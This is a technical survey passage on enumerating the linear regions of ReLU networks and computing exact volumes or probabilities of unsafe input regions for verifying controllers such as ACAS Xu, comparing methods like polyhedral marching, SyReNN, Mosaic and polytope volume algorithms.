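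The backward computation also applies the input box last, so a small box saves no work until the end. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, restrict the inputs from the start and argue that a backward computation alone would lose the efficiency this brings. A parking task in *PREMAP* (2024) shows how much work can be wasted. Its network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, small enough to compute exact preimages for comparison. Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 on/off combinations, but 20 lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces, so at least 99.98% of the combinations contain no input. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, call exact preimages intractable because the time to compute them grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Matoba and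 Fleuret conjecture that computing a preimage takes about as much computation as a yes-or-no verification, but concede that practical speed depends on clever implementations. They demonstrate their method on a network with 16 neurons.

Matoba and Fleuret wanted to compute exactly which positions an aircraft can reach if it follows the network's advice. An earlier method divided the inputs into cells, some of which lie across a boundary between two advisories. An exact preimage has no such cells. Matoba and Fleuret found that at least 5.1% of the cells lie across a boundary with 40 cells per side over three inputs, and at least 1.0% with 200 per side, or 8 million cells.

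### From one region to its neighbours

Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, find new patterns by walking across the input space. Their algorithm takes a network, a polytope of inputs and one starting point inside it, and returns every linear region in the polytope together with its affine function:

1. Run the network on the starting point and record the activation pattern.
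2. Write down the region's inequalities, one per neuron, and delete those that do not bound it.
3. For each inequality that remains, work out the pattern on the other side, and put it on a waiting list unless it is already there or already processed.
4. Take the next pattern from the list and go back to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

Step 2 takes most of the computing time. Many of the 300 inequalities of an ACAS Xu region are redundant, meaning that the others already imply them. The rest each correspond to a facet, a flat side of the polytope with one dimension less than the polytope. To test an inequality $a^\top x \le b$, one maximizes $a^\top x$ subject to all the other inequalities. If the maximum is at most $b$, the inequality is redundant. Exact duplicates must be removed first, because testing each copy against all the others would delete both and lose a facet. In the worst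 case this takes one linear program per neuron in every region, or about $N^{n+1}$ linear programs for $N$ neurons, $n$ inputs and about $N^n$ regions (Vincent and Schwager give the looser bound $N^{2n}$). A quick preliminary check against the region's bounding box removed up to 90% of the redundant inequalities in their tests.

Step 3 needs care because several neurons in different layers can switch at the same facet. Every neuron's $z$ is a continuous function of the input, so a neuron can switch at a facet only if its $z$ is zero on the whole facet. Since $z$ is affine inside the region, either the neuron's inequality is the facet's inequality up to scaling, or its $z$ is zero throughout the region. All other neurons keep their states. Vincent and Schwager prove this and derive the update from it. The update goes through the layers in order, recomputes $z$ for each candidate neuron using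 the updated states of earlier layers, and chooses the state whose inequality is the reverse of the facet's. If the new $z$ is zero throughout, the neuron imposes no condition and counts as off.

The network from Stargalla and colleagues shows why the second possibility matters. The region $0 < x_2 < x_1$ has the pattern 110010, and one of its facets lies on the line $x_2 = 0$. Three neurons have that line as their boundary: the second and third in the first layer, which compute $x_2$ and $-x_2$, and the second in the second layer, which receives $q = x_2$. Switching only these three gives 101000, a pattern that no input has. The last neuron must also switch, because it receives $r$, which is zero throughout the old region and $-x_2$ in the new one. The first neuron of the second layer has $z = x_2 - x_1$ on both sides, so its boundary is the diagonal and it stays off. The correct pattern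 is therefore 101001, which differs from the old one in four neurons.

The walk reaches every region because the input polytope is convex. A straight line from a point in the starting region to a point in any other region stays inside the polytope, and for almost every choice of the two points, it crosses between regions through the interior of a facet. The algorithm takes each of these crossings as a step, so the enumeration is complete when the waiting list is empty. Only the patterns have to stay in memory, at 300 bits each for ACAS Xu, and finished polytopes can go to disk. The nnenum tool also produces regions one at a time, but doesn't record which ones are neighbours.

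To get the violating regions, one adds the specification's inequalities to each region, as in the derivation of $P_s$. It is tempting to save time by walking on only from regions that contain a violation. That can miss some of them. Consider a network with one input,

$$y = \max(0, x-1) + \max(0, -x-1),$$

on the interval from $-3$ to $3$, where an output of at least 1 is unsafe. The violating inputs are those with $x \le -2$ or $x \ge 2$, a third of the interval. Between them lies the region from $-1$ to $1$, where the output is zero. A walk that starts on the left and stops at regions without violations never gets to the right-hand side, so it reports a violation rate of one sixth.

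Vincent and Schwager prove that the shortcut is safe if the output set is connected, as a single polyhedron always is, and the network is a homeomorphism, a continuous function with a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then connected. To check that a network is a homeomorphism, they compute the determinants of the square blocks in the top left corner of each region's matrix $W_s$. For every block size, the determinant must be nonzero and have the same sign in all regions. Few controllers can pass this test. A network with different numbers of inputs and outputs fails automatically, and their largest example, a model of an aircraft that taxis by camera, also failed. The test also needs the matrices of all regions, so for a single pass through a network it requires the same enumeration that the shortcut was supposed to reduce. Their 15-fold speed-up comes from a case where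 they apply one small network many times in a row and check only one copy.

### From concrete inputs to paths

Running the network on ordinary inputs also produces activation patterns. Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, borrow this idea from software testing. Each ReLU acts as an if-statement, so a run of the network follows one path through the program. The conditions along that path, written in terms of the unknown input, describe all the inputs that would follow it. The path is an activation pattern, and the conditions are the inequalities that define its linear region. Collecting these conditions is called symbolic execution. Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021), in *NEUROSPF*, translate a trained network into Java so that an existing symbolic execution tool can analyse it.

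SpaceScanner, a tool by Converse and colleagues, takes a concrete input, collects the constraints that describe the network's response to it, and repeats this with other inputs. It rejects inputs whose responses it has already seen, so each new set of constraints covers a new part of the input space. A separate procedure then measures the regions these constraints define. *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* (Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues, 2020) applies the approach to ACAS Xu.

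This method finds regions without solving a linear program, and every region on the list contains an input. However, the loop has no natural end. If the inputs are drawn at random from the box, a region that fills one millionth of it takes a million draws on average to find, and a long run of rejected inputs does not prove that no regions are left. A solver could instead look for an input outside all the regions found so far, and the loop could stop when there is none. But an input is outside a region if it violates any one of the region's inequalities, so each ACAS Xu region adds a choice among up to 300 alternatives to the solver's problem. A better test is to add up the measured shares of all collected regions. Once they total 1, the enumeration is complete, apart from regions of zero volume. Before that point, SpaceScanner returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability, which tighten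 as it explores more paths.

### Exact pictures of two-dimensional slices

*SyReNN*, by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, keeps the enumeration exact but restricts the input set to a polygon in a two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as all positions of the intruder aircraft at fixed speeds and a fixed heading. Given a network and such a polygon, the tool divides the polygon into smaller ones on which the network is affine.

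Like the vertex methods, SyReNN propagates regions forward and stores their corners, but it needs no face lattice. In two dimensions, listing the corners in counter-clockwise order already determines the edges, and a line that cuts through a convex polygon crosses its boundary at two points, so each cut creates just two new corners. Sotoudeh and colleagues prove that the result is a correct partition. They also give a version for any dimension, which splits a polytope by first splitting its facets, recursively down to single edges. When they tried such approaches, the overhead of tracking all the faces was too high in higher dimensions.

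They defend their choice of corners over inequalities with two timings on ACAS Xu. Converting a single polygon through the first layer as a list of inequalities took over 0.1 seconds, about as long as SyReNN needs for a whole slice. Finding one region with a linear-programming solver, with a variable for every node of the network, took over 0.3 seconds. These timings are evidence against two clumsy ways of using inequalities. Neither method uses star sets, which on a slice would need no conversion and only two variables in each linear program, so the comparison between corners and star sets remains open.

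The violating polygons in a slice give the violation rate for the two free inputs when the other three are fixed. A single slice has no five-dimensional volume, so its rate is not the rate for the whole ACAS Xu box, which is the average of the slice rates over all values of the other three inputs. One could estimate this average from randomly chosen slices, and the only statistical error would come from the choice of slices, since the area within each one is exact.

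### All counterexample regions for a nonlinear specification

All the specifications so far have been linear. Teuber and colleagues derive theirs from the physics of the controlled system, where a rule such as "this advisory still allows the aircraft to avoid a collision" turns into polynomial inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Their algorithm, Mosaic, reduces such a specification to linear problems that existing verifiers can handle:

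1. Enclose each polynomial constraint between piecewise linear bounds.
2. Divide the input space into pieces according to the linear input constraints, and for each piece collect all the output conditions that count as unsafe there.
3. Pass each piece to a verifier for linear specifications. When the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the activation pattern of that input. This gives a counterexample region, a polytope of inputs on which the network is affine. Continue until no further region remains.
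4. Ask a solver for polynomial arithmetic whether each region contains an input that violates the original specification, and discard the regions that don't.

The verifier in step 3 is nnenum, which can also be made to enumerate all the regions. Step 4 would be impractical on the whole network, because the algebraic method that Teuber and colleagues use as their reference takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Within one region, the affine function replaces the network, so only the network's inputs remain as variables. Step 2 matters just as much for the running time, because it groups the unsafe conditions by input piece so that the verifier never explores the same inputs twice. In their aircraft study, Teuber and colleagues estimate that a naive rewriting of the specification could produce up to 39 trillion separate problems, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

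That study covers eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, close to the size of the ACAS Xu networks. Mosaic proved two of them safe for intruders in level flight and listed the counterexample regions of the other six. It found tens of thousands of these regions for the worst two networks.

Adding up the volumes of those regions gives only an upper bound on the violation volume. A region survives step 4 if it contains one real violation, but because the linear bounds are loose, it may also contain inputs that satisfy the polynomial specification. Without step 4, the sum could also include regions with no real violations, as it would for one of the two safe networks, where every counterexample the linear stage found was spurious. Computing the exact volume would require cutting each region with the polynomial inequalities, which leaves curved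 pieces instead of polytopes. With a linear specification, the regions of step 3 are exactly the violating ones, so their volumes add up to the violation volume.

### What each method hands to a volume routine

A volume routine needs a complete list of bounded polytopes in input coordinates, and the fewer inequalities each one has, the better.

| Method | Is the list provably complete? | Redundant inequalities | Form of the output |
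|---|---|---|---|
| Exact preimages | Yes | Stay in | Lists of inequalities |
| Polyhedral marching | Yes, if the walk covers the whole box | Removed in every region | Lists of facets, with neighbours |
| SpaceScanner | Only once the measured shares add up to 1 | One inequality per neuron to begin with | Constraints of each path |
| SyReNN | Yes, within the slice | None, since it stores corners | Polygons with ordered corners |
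| Mosaic | Yes, if step 3 runs to the end | Depends on the verifier | Polytopes, exact only for linear specifications |

SyReNN's output is the most convenient, because the area of a polygon follows directly from its corners, but this works only in two dimensions. For the full ACAS Xu box, the marching method's output is closest to what a volume routine needs, because it lists each region's facets without redundant inequalities. Producing these lists takes a lot of computation, since the method must run linear programs to find the facets of every region in the box, even those without violations, to reach the neighboring regions. Adding the specification's inequalities can then make some of those facets redundant. The other methods can leave redundant inequalities in place during the enumeration and run the same linear programs once at the end, on the violating regions alone. For property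 2, this takes at most 314 small linear programs per region, and removing the redundant inequalities doesn't change the polytope's volume.

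## When the volumes may be added

The violation volume is a sum over activation patterns, and the sum is correct only if the overlaps between regions have zero volume. Every input has exactly one activation pattern, but software stores each region as a closed polytope, with $z \ge 0$ for a neuron that is on and $z \le 0$ for one that is off. An input with $z = 0$ satisfies both conditions, so polytopes with different patterns can share points.

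Take two different patterns, and go through the neurons layer by layer until the first one, neuron $i$, whose state differs. The earlier layers have the same states under both patterns, so both give neuron $i$ the same affine function of the input, $z_i = w^\top x + t$. One polytope requires $z_i \ge 0$ and the other $z_i \le 0$, so any input in both has

$$w^\top x + t = 0 .$$

If $w$ is not zero, this equation describes a hyperplane, which has no volume. If $w$ is zero and $t$ is not, $z_i$ is a nonzero constant and one of the two polytopes is empty. The polytopes can overlap in a set of positive volume only if both $w$ and $t$ are zero, and that case needs separate treatment. The violating regions lie inside the linear regions, so they cannot overlap any more than the linear regions do.

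The same argument works for probabilities if the inputs have a density, because a set with zero volume then has zero probability. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses star sets to cut the input space into polytopes, integrates a density over each one, and adds the results. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes both this method and SpaceScanner as dividing the input space into disjoint polytopes. The argument fails if a region boundary lies at a value that an input takes with positive probability, such as 0 for a sensor that reads exactly 0 a tenth of the time. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues avoid this problem for categorical features such as race and sex by propagating every combination of categories separately.

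### The small network and the partition check

For the small network on the unit square, the star-set enumeration found four triangular linear regions, three of which contain violating inputs. The violating region for pattern 11 is a trapezoid with parallel sides of length ½ and 1, ¼ apart, so its area is $\tfrac{3}{16}$. The other two violating regions are triangles with base ½ and height ¼.

| Pattern | Area of the linear region | Area of the violating region | Violating area in star coefficients |
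|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 5/16 | 5/4 |

The violation volume is $\tfrac{5}{16}$. Since the square has area 1, the violation rate is also $\tfrac{5}{16}$, or 31.25%.

The areas of the linear regions add up to 1, the area of the input box. One can check any enumeration by adding the volumes of all the linear regions, including those without violations, and comparing the total with the volume of the box. If the total is too small, regions are missing, and if it is too large, some regions overlap or appear twice. The check isn't conclusive, since a missing region and a duplicate of the same size cancel out.

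It can also take much longer than the measurement itself. In the StarV experiments of Tran and colleagues, network 1.6 and property 2 gave 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 contained violations. Checking the partition there would mean measuring almost five times as many sets. When the whole input box violates the property, though, the check takes no extra work. This happened for network 1.7 with property 3 and network 1.9 with property 4, two of the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out when they tested those properties. For network 1.7, all 500 output sets were unsafe and their probabilities added up to 0.986574. For network 1.9, all 471 were unsafe, with a total of 0.989244. Both totals match the probability of the input set to six digits. (They are below 1 because the input set does not hold all of the Gaussian's probability.)

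The same comparison shows a problem in StarV's faster mode, which drops sets whose probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of $10^{-5}$, StarV kept 190 sets for network 1.7 and reported an upper bound of 0.985307 on the violation probability. This is below the exact value of 0.986574, although an upper bound should account for every dropped set. Either the bound leaves out some sets or some of the probabilities are wrong.

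### Neurons and outputs that stay at exactly zero

The disjointness argument does not cover a neuron whose $z$ is zero throughout a region with positive volume. Every point in such a region satisfies both $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$, so an enumeration that keeps both closed branches lists the region twice, with the same inputs and outputs.

In the two-layer example from Stargalla and colleagues, which has no biases, this happens in every region. Wherever $x_2$ is positive, $r = \max(0, -x_2)$ is zero, so the second-layer neuron that receives $r$ has $z = 0$. Wherever $x_2$ is negative, the same is true of the neuron that receives $q = \max(0, x_2)$. If both branches are kept, each of the two violating triangles of area $\tfrac18$ is counted twice, and the violation volume comes out as $\tfrac12$ instead of $\tfrac14$. The partition check reveals the error, because the areas of the linear regions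 add up to 8 but the box has area 4. Dividing the violation volume by that total instead of by the known volume of the box would be a mistake. It would give the correct fraction here, but only because every region is counted exactly twice.

$k$ such neurons produce $2^k$ copies of a region. They are likely in networks without biases and in pruned networks, where pruning has set all the weights and the bias of some neurons to zero. A neuron pruned this way has $z = 0$ on the entire input box, so ten of them would multiply the sum by 1,024.

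A strict sign test prevents the duplication. If $l$ and $u$ are the smallest and largest values of $z_i$ over the current set, the algorithm should split only when $l < 0 < u$. When $l = u = 0$, it then keeps a single copy of the set, which can count the neuron as on or off because the ReLU outputs 0 either way. The star algorithm already does this, since it tests for $l \ge 0$ before it considers splitting.

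Xiang and colleagues define the off side by the strict inequality $z_i < 0$, which makes the off copy empty when $z_i$ is zero throughout. This also solves the problem in theory, but a linear program cannot impose a strict inequality, and code that uses $z_i \le 0$ instead brings the duplicate back. The backward method of Matoba and Fleuret uses closed conditions on both sides. This does not affect the set of violating inputs it finds, but adding the volumes can count the same volume twice. One can remove the duplicates by minimizing $z_i$ over each final polytope for every neuron marked as off. If any of these minimums is 0, one discards the polytope, because the copy with that neuron on covers the same inputs.

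The same problem is more common in convolutional networks. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* also splits sets at max-pooling layers, which output the largest entry in each small group. If a ReLU layer comes first, two entries in a group often tie for the largest over a whole region because both are zero. Splitting with closed conditions would then give two copies of the region, whatever the biases are, unless the algorithm breaks ties by a fixed rule.

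A network's output can also equal the specification's limit across a whole region. In the small network, the output is 0 on the whole triangle for pattern 00. That triangle contributes $\tfrac14$ to the violation volume if "unsafe" means $y \le 0$, and nothing if it means $y < 0$. Measuring the safe inputs with $y \ge 0$ and the unsafe inputs with $y \le 0$ counts the triangle in both volumes. Boetius and colleagues must exclude this case to prove that their bounds on the probability converge. They point out that shifting the limit by a small $\varepsilon$ can avoid it, since a network has only finitely many flat regions and so only finitely many limits cause this problem. The shift changes the specification slightly, so it is better to decide first whether the limit itself counts as a violation.

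### Unsafe sets that overlap

Suppose the unsafe set is a union of polyhedra $U_1, \dots, U_m$. Within one linear region, let $Q_j$ be the polytope of inputs whose outputs lie in $U_j$. An input can belong to several of these polytopes, so adding their volumes can count it more than once. Different linear regions still do not overlap, so the correction is needed only inside each region. The inclusion–exclusion formula gives it:

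$$\operatorname{vol}\Big(\bigcup_j Q_j\Big) = \sum_j \operatorname{vol}(Q_j) - \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{vol}(Q_i \cap Q_j) + \sum_{i<j<k} \operatorname{vol}(Q_i \cap Q_j \cap Q_k) - \cdots$$

Each intersection is again a polytope. As Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues explain, one gets its inequalities by joining the lists of the polytopes involved.

The small network without its output layer gives an example, where an input is unsafe if $h_1 \ge \tfrac14$ or $h_2 \ge \tfrac14$. In the region for pattern 11, each condition holds on an area of $\tfrac{9}{64}$, and both hold together on $\tfrac{4}{64}$. Adding the two areas gives $\tfrac{18}{64}$, but inclusion–exclusion subtracts the overlap and gives the correct $\tfrac{14}{64}$. The safe part of the region confirms this, since it is a square of area $\tfrac{2}{64}$ and the whole region has area $\tfrac{16}{64}$.

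The formula has $2^m - 1$ terms for each region, which quickly becomes too many. Alternatively, we can cut the union into pieces that don't overlap and add their volumes. In the example, one piece has $h_1 \ge \tfrac14$ and the other has $h_2 \ge \tfrac14$ but $h_1 \le \tfrac14$. Their areas, $\tfrac{9}{64}$ and $\tfrac{5}{64}$, add up to the area of the union. *A framework for general discrete probability calculations* (2026) describes the idea in terms of logic. Three statements about a point can be true or false in eight combinations, and no two of these can hold together. Any claim built from the three statements corresponds to a set of these combinations, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

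For polyhedra, one need not go through every combination. If $U_1$ has $r$ inequalities, the part of $U_2$ outside $U_1$ splits into at most $r$ convex pieces: the points that break the first inequality, those that satisfy the first but break the second, and so on. For the specification "advise a strong right turn", whose unsafe set is a union of four half-spaces, inclusion–exclusion needs up to 15 volumes per region, but four are enough if one cuts the unsafe set according to which of the other advisories has the best score. One can also measure the inputs on which "strong right" wins, which form a single polytope in each region, and subtract their volume from that of the region. (Subtraction loses accuracy when the violating part is very small.)

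Specifications about behaviour over time produce much larger unions. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) considers a car, controlled by a neural network, that follows another car. The specification describes a dangerous pattern in which the distance between the cars is unsafe at some time step up to $T$ and stays unsafe for the next five steps. The pattern can start at any of these time steps, so the set of initial conditions that lead to it is a union of ProbStars, which are star sets that carry a probability. The ProbStars overlap because a long unsafe spell contains many possible starting times. With one ProbStar per starting time, $T = 10$ gives 11 ProbStars and 2,047 terms in the formula, while $T = 30$ gives about 2.1 billion terms, although many of the intersections may be empty.

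Tran gives the inclusion–exclusion formula for this probability and a simple lower bound, the largest probability of any single ProbStar. His sums run over distinct indices, which the reader must treat as unordered pairs and triples, since otherwise the formula subtracts each pairwise overlap twice. StarV's exact mode computes the probability of the union, and its approximate mode gives only a lower and an upper bound.

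For the car, Tran reports a probability between 0.01902 and 0.01907 for $T = 20$, and between 0.0121 and 0.0125 for $T = 30$. But a pattern that starts within 20 steps also starts within 30, so the probability of the union can't fall as $T$ grows. At least one of the two intervals must be wrong unless the runs differed in something besides $T$, such as the treatment of five-step windows that extend past the last simulated step.

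Some comparisons involve many intersections but need no inclusion–exclusion. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues measure how differently a network treats two groups by finding the inputs it accepts for each group, with all other features equal. Star-set analysis returns polytopes $A_1, \dots, A_N$ for the first group and $B_1, \dots, B_M$ for the second. The volume accepted for the first group but not the second is

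$$\sum_i \operatorname{vol}(A_i) - \sum_{i,j} \operatorname{vol}(A_i \cap B_j).$$

The $A_i$ overlap only on boundaries, and so do the $B_j$. Two different intersections $A_i \cap B_j$ therefore share no volume, so the double sum of their volumes is exact.

### Volumes belong to the input space

A network can flatten or fold its input space, so the volume of the unsafe outputs does not determine the volume of the inputs that produce them. In the small network, the triangle for pattern 00 has area ¼, but all its inputs give the output 0. Each of the three violating regions produces exactly the outputs from ½ to 1. The lengths of these three output intervals add up to $\tfrac32$ and their union has length $\tfrac12$, but the violation volume is $\tfrac{5}{16}$.

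Volumes in the output space are not comparable with volumes in the input space, even for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and five outputs. On each linear region, the network multiplies volume by $|\det W_s|$, which changes from region to region and is zero wherever the network flattens the region. One should therefore map the unsafe outputs back to the input space before measuring volume, a step that *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues describe one of their core operations as computing the volume of output polytopes, but the formulas for their fairness measures are all integrals over the input space.

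Star sets add one more conversion, because their predicates describe coefficients $\alpha$ instead of inputs. The two are related by $x = v_0 + V\alpha$, where $v_0$ and $V$ are the centre and basis of the input box. If $V$ is square, a predicate $P$ describes an input region with volume

$$|\det V| \cdot \operatorname{vol}(P).$$

For the small network, both diagonal entries of $V$ are ½, so its determinant is ¼. The three violating predicates have a total area of $\tfrac54$, and multiplying by ¼ gives $\tfrac{5}{16}$ again.

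The basis in this formula must be the initial one, because the predicate always refers to the original inputs. After the first affine step in the small network, the basis vectors are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and the absolute value of their determinant is ½. Using this determinant would double the result to $\tfrac58$. In an ACAS Xu network, the basis matrix in a hidden layer isn't square, so it has no determinant.

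The determinant is the same for every region, so it cancels when one computes a violation rate. Dividing the predicate area of $\tfrac54$ by 4, the area of the square $-1 \le \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \le 1$, gives $\tfrac{5}{16}$. This also works for ACAS Xu property 4, where $V$ has five rows but only four columns. To compute the four-dimensional volume, one replaces the determinant with $\sqrt{\det(V^\top V)}$, which for a box is the product of the four half-widths.

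Probabilities need the factor $|\det V|$ only if the density is given for the inputs. In that case, one multiplies the density at $v_0 + V\alpha$ by $|\det V|$ and then integrates over $\alpha$. A ProbStar's distribution applies to the coefficients, so its probability is the chance that $\alpha$ satisfies the predicate.

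## Computing the volume or probability of one region

Exact enumeration describes each violating region by a list of linear inequalities: the bounds of the input box, one inequality for each split on the way to the output layer, and the inequalities of the specification. To compute the region's volume, one usually removes redundant inequalities, finds the vertices of the polytope that the rest define, and divides it into simplices, whose volumes have a simple formula.

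### Deleting redundant inequalities

Later cuts often make earlier inequalities redundant. In the small network on the unit square, the star-set enumeration describes the violating region for pattern 11 by seven inequalities, four from the box, two from the neurons and one from the specification:

$$-1 \le \alpha_1 \le 1, \quad -1 \le \alpha_2 \le 1, \quad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 0, \quad \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 0, \quad \alpha_1 \ge \tfrac12 .$$

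The region is a trapezoid, so four of the seven inequalities define it and the other three are redundant. The linear-program test from polyhedral marching finds them. For $\alpha_2 \le 1$, the maximum of $\alpha_2$ subject to the other six inequalities is 1, at the corner $(1,1)$, so this inequality is redundant. The lower limits on $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are redundant by the same test.

Dropping a row for the test can leave the polytope unbounded in that direction, so the linear program has no maximum. A temporary, looser limit such as $\alpha_2 \le 2$ prevents this without changing the test's result.

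### From inequalities to corners

A corner of a five-dimensional polytope is a point where at least five facets meet. One could find the corners by solving every set of five inequalities as equations and keeping the solutions that satisfy all the others, but 314 inequalities give about 25 billion such sets. Better algorithms move from corner to corner along the edges or use duality, as Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues do in their fairness verifier.

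The dual method moves the origin to a point inside the polytope, scales each inequality so that its right-hand side is 1, and treats the left-hand coefficients of each inequality as a point. For the trapezoid, with the origin moved to $\alpha = (\tfrac34, 0)$, the row $\alpha_1 \le 1$ becomes the point $(4, 0)$ and the row $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 0$ becomes $(-\tfrac43, \tfrac43)$. Each facet of the convex hull of all the resulting points corresponds to one corner of the original polytope. For example, the edge between $(4, 0)$ and $(-\tfrac43, \tfrac43)$ corresponds to the corner $(1,1)$. The redundant row $\alpha_2 \le 1$ becomes $(0,1)$, which lies on that edge and is not a corner of the hull. A convex hull routine therefore also finds the redundant inequalities.

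The number of corners depends strongly on the dimension. By McMullen's upper bound theorem, a five-dimensional polytope with $m$ facets has at most $(m-3)(m-4)$ corners. This bound is 272 for 20 facets, and 96,410 if all 314 inequalities of an ACAS Xu region were facets. In ten dimensions, a polytope with 20 facets can have as many as 4,004 corners.

### Cutting the polytope into simplices

A simplex is the convex hull of $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions that do not all lie in one hyperplane: a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space. If its corners are $v_0, \dots, v_d$, its volume is

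$$\frac{1}{d!}\,\bigl|\det(v_1 - v_0,\; \dots,\; v_d - v_0)\bigr| .$$

In input coordinates, the trapezoid has corners $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(\tfrac34, \tfrac34)$. The diagonal from $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ to $(1,1)$ cuts it into two triangles. The lower triangle has determinant $\tfrac14$ and the upper one $\tfrac18$, so their areas are $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac1{16}$, which add up to the $\tfrac{3}{16}$ found before.

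In higher dimensions, one can choose a corner of the region, divide every facet that does not contain it into simplices of one dimension less, and join each of these to the corner. The facets are divided recursively in the same way, and the number of simplices grows quickly. A $d$-dimensional box gives $d!$ simplices, which is 120 in five dimensions and about 3.6 million in ten. Because many larger faces can share a smaller one, faster versions compute each face's volume once and store it.

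Lasserre's method avoids corners altogether and works directly on the inequalities $a_i^\top x \le b_i$. It builds a pyramid over each facet $F_i$ with its tip at the origin:

$$\operatorname{vol}_d(P) = \frac1d \sum_i \frac{b_i}{\|a_i\|}\,\operatorname{vol}_{d-1}(F_i).$$

The fraction is the height of the pyramid, and it is negative if the origin violates the facet's inequality. In star coefficients, the side $\alpha_1 = 1$ of the trapezoid has height 1 and length 2, the side $\alpha_1 = \tfrac12$ has height $-\tfrac12$ and length 1, and the slanted sides pass through the origin, so their height is zero. The area is $\tfrac12(2 - \tfrac12) = \tfrac34$, as before. To find the volume of a facet, the method uses the facet's equation to eliminate one variable and applies the formula again. Redundant rows can make this recursion much larger. In five dimensions, it can reach $m(m-1)(m-2)(m-3)$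 edges, counting repeats, which is about 116,000 for 20 rows but 9.5 billion for 314.

Lawrence's formula needs the corners but no simplices. It requires a polytope with exactly $d$ facets at every corner. One picks a vector $c$ that is not perpendicular to any edge. For each corner $v$, one collects the rows of its $d$ facets in a matrix $A_v$ and solves $A_v^\top \gamma = c$. The volume is then

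$$\sum_v \frac{(c^\top v)^d}{d!\,|\det A_v|\,\gamma_1 \cdots \gamma_d}.$$

For the trapezoid and $c = (2,1)$, the four terms are $\tfrac18$, $-\tfrac12$, $\tfrac32$ and $-\tfrac38$, which sum to $\tfrac34$. The choice of $c$ does not affect the sum in exact arithmetic, but it can in floating-point arithmetic. With $c = (1, 0.001)$, which is almost perpendicular to the two vertical sides, the terms range from $-499.5$ to $500.5$ while their exact sum is still $0.75$, so the subtraction loses about three digits of accuracy.

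### Up to what dimension this works

Computing the volume of a polytope is #P-hard when the dimension is part of the input. The standard source for running times in practice is Büeler, Enge and Fukuda (2000), *Exact Volume Computation for Polytopes*, who implemented all the algorithms they could find and ran them on the same polytopes. Enge (2020), in *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes* repeated the experiment on a laptop, using the original code where he still had it. The computations ran 37 to 450 times faster than in 1997, but the ranking of the algorithms had not changed. The table gives some of his times in seconds. The triangulation method shown is the fastest of those in the study, and both it and Lawrence's formula need the polytope's corners first.

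| Dimension | Facets | Corners | Finding the corners | Triangulation | Lasserre | Lawrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 25 | 2,596 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.1 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,180 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 25 | 7,724 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.15 |
| 14 (cube) | 28 | 16,384 | 0.56 | 35 | 0.093 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 59 | 177 | 100 | 0.15 | 83 | intractable |
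| 15 | 368 | 32 | 22 | 0.32 | intractable | intractable |

Adding five facets makes the triangulation about four times slower in eight dimensions and eight times slower in ten. A polytope's shape affects the running time as much as its dimension does. Triangulation is better for polytopes with many facets and few corners. Lasserre's method is fast on polytopes with few facets and many corners, and violating regions usually have this shape. For example, a five-dimensional region with 20 facets has at least 62 corners if exactly five facets meet at each corner, as they do when the cuts are in general position.

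Büeler and colleagues found Lawrence's formula numerically unstable, although it looks like the best choice for such regions. Enge also advises against it, at least in their version with a randomly chosen $c$. Another method in their study, which uses a Delaunay triangulation, returned wrong volumes for all four of the eight- and ten-dimensional polytopes in the table, in both 1997 and 2020.

These results put the practical limit at about ten dimensions for polytopes with a few dozen facets and about 15 for convenient shapes. Enge writes that even after twenty years one cannot go much further. However, *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice*, a 2018 paper on the software package Normaliz, disputes a claim that such packages cannot handle general polytopes above dimension 15. The limit hardly matters for ACAS Xu, because its regions have five dimensions, fewer than any polytope in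 the benchmark. A single region is therefore easy to measure, and the difficulty is the number of regions.

"Exact" can describe the formulas or the arithmetic. Vinci, the program by Büeler and colleagues, uses exact formulas but evaluates them in floating-point arithmetic, so the result contains rounding errors. Normaliz does not rely on floating-point arithmetic. Because a computer stores every weight as a binary fraction, the true volume of a region is a rational number, which exact arithmetic could find. However, if the enumeration rounded the inequalities, exact arithmetic would give the exact volume of a slightly different polytope.

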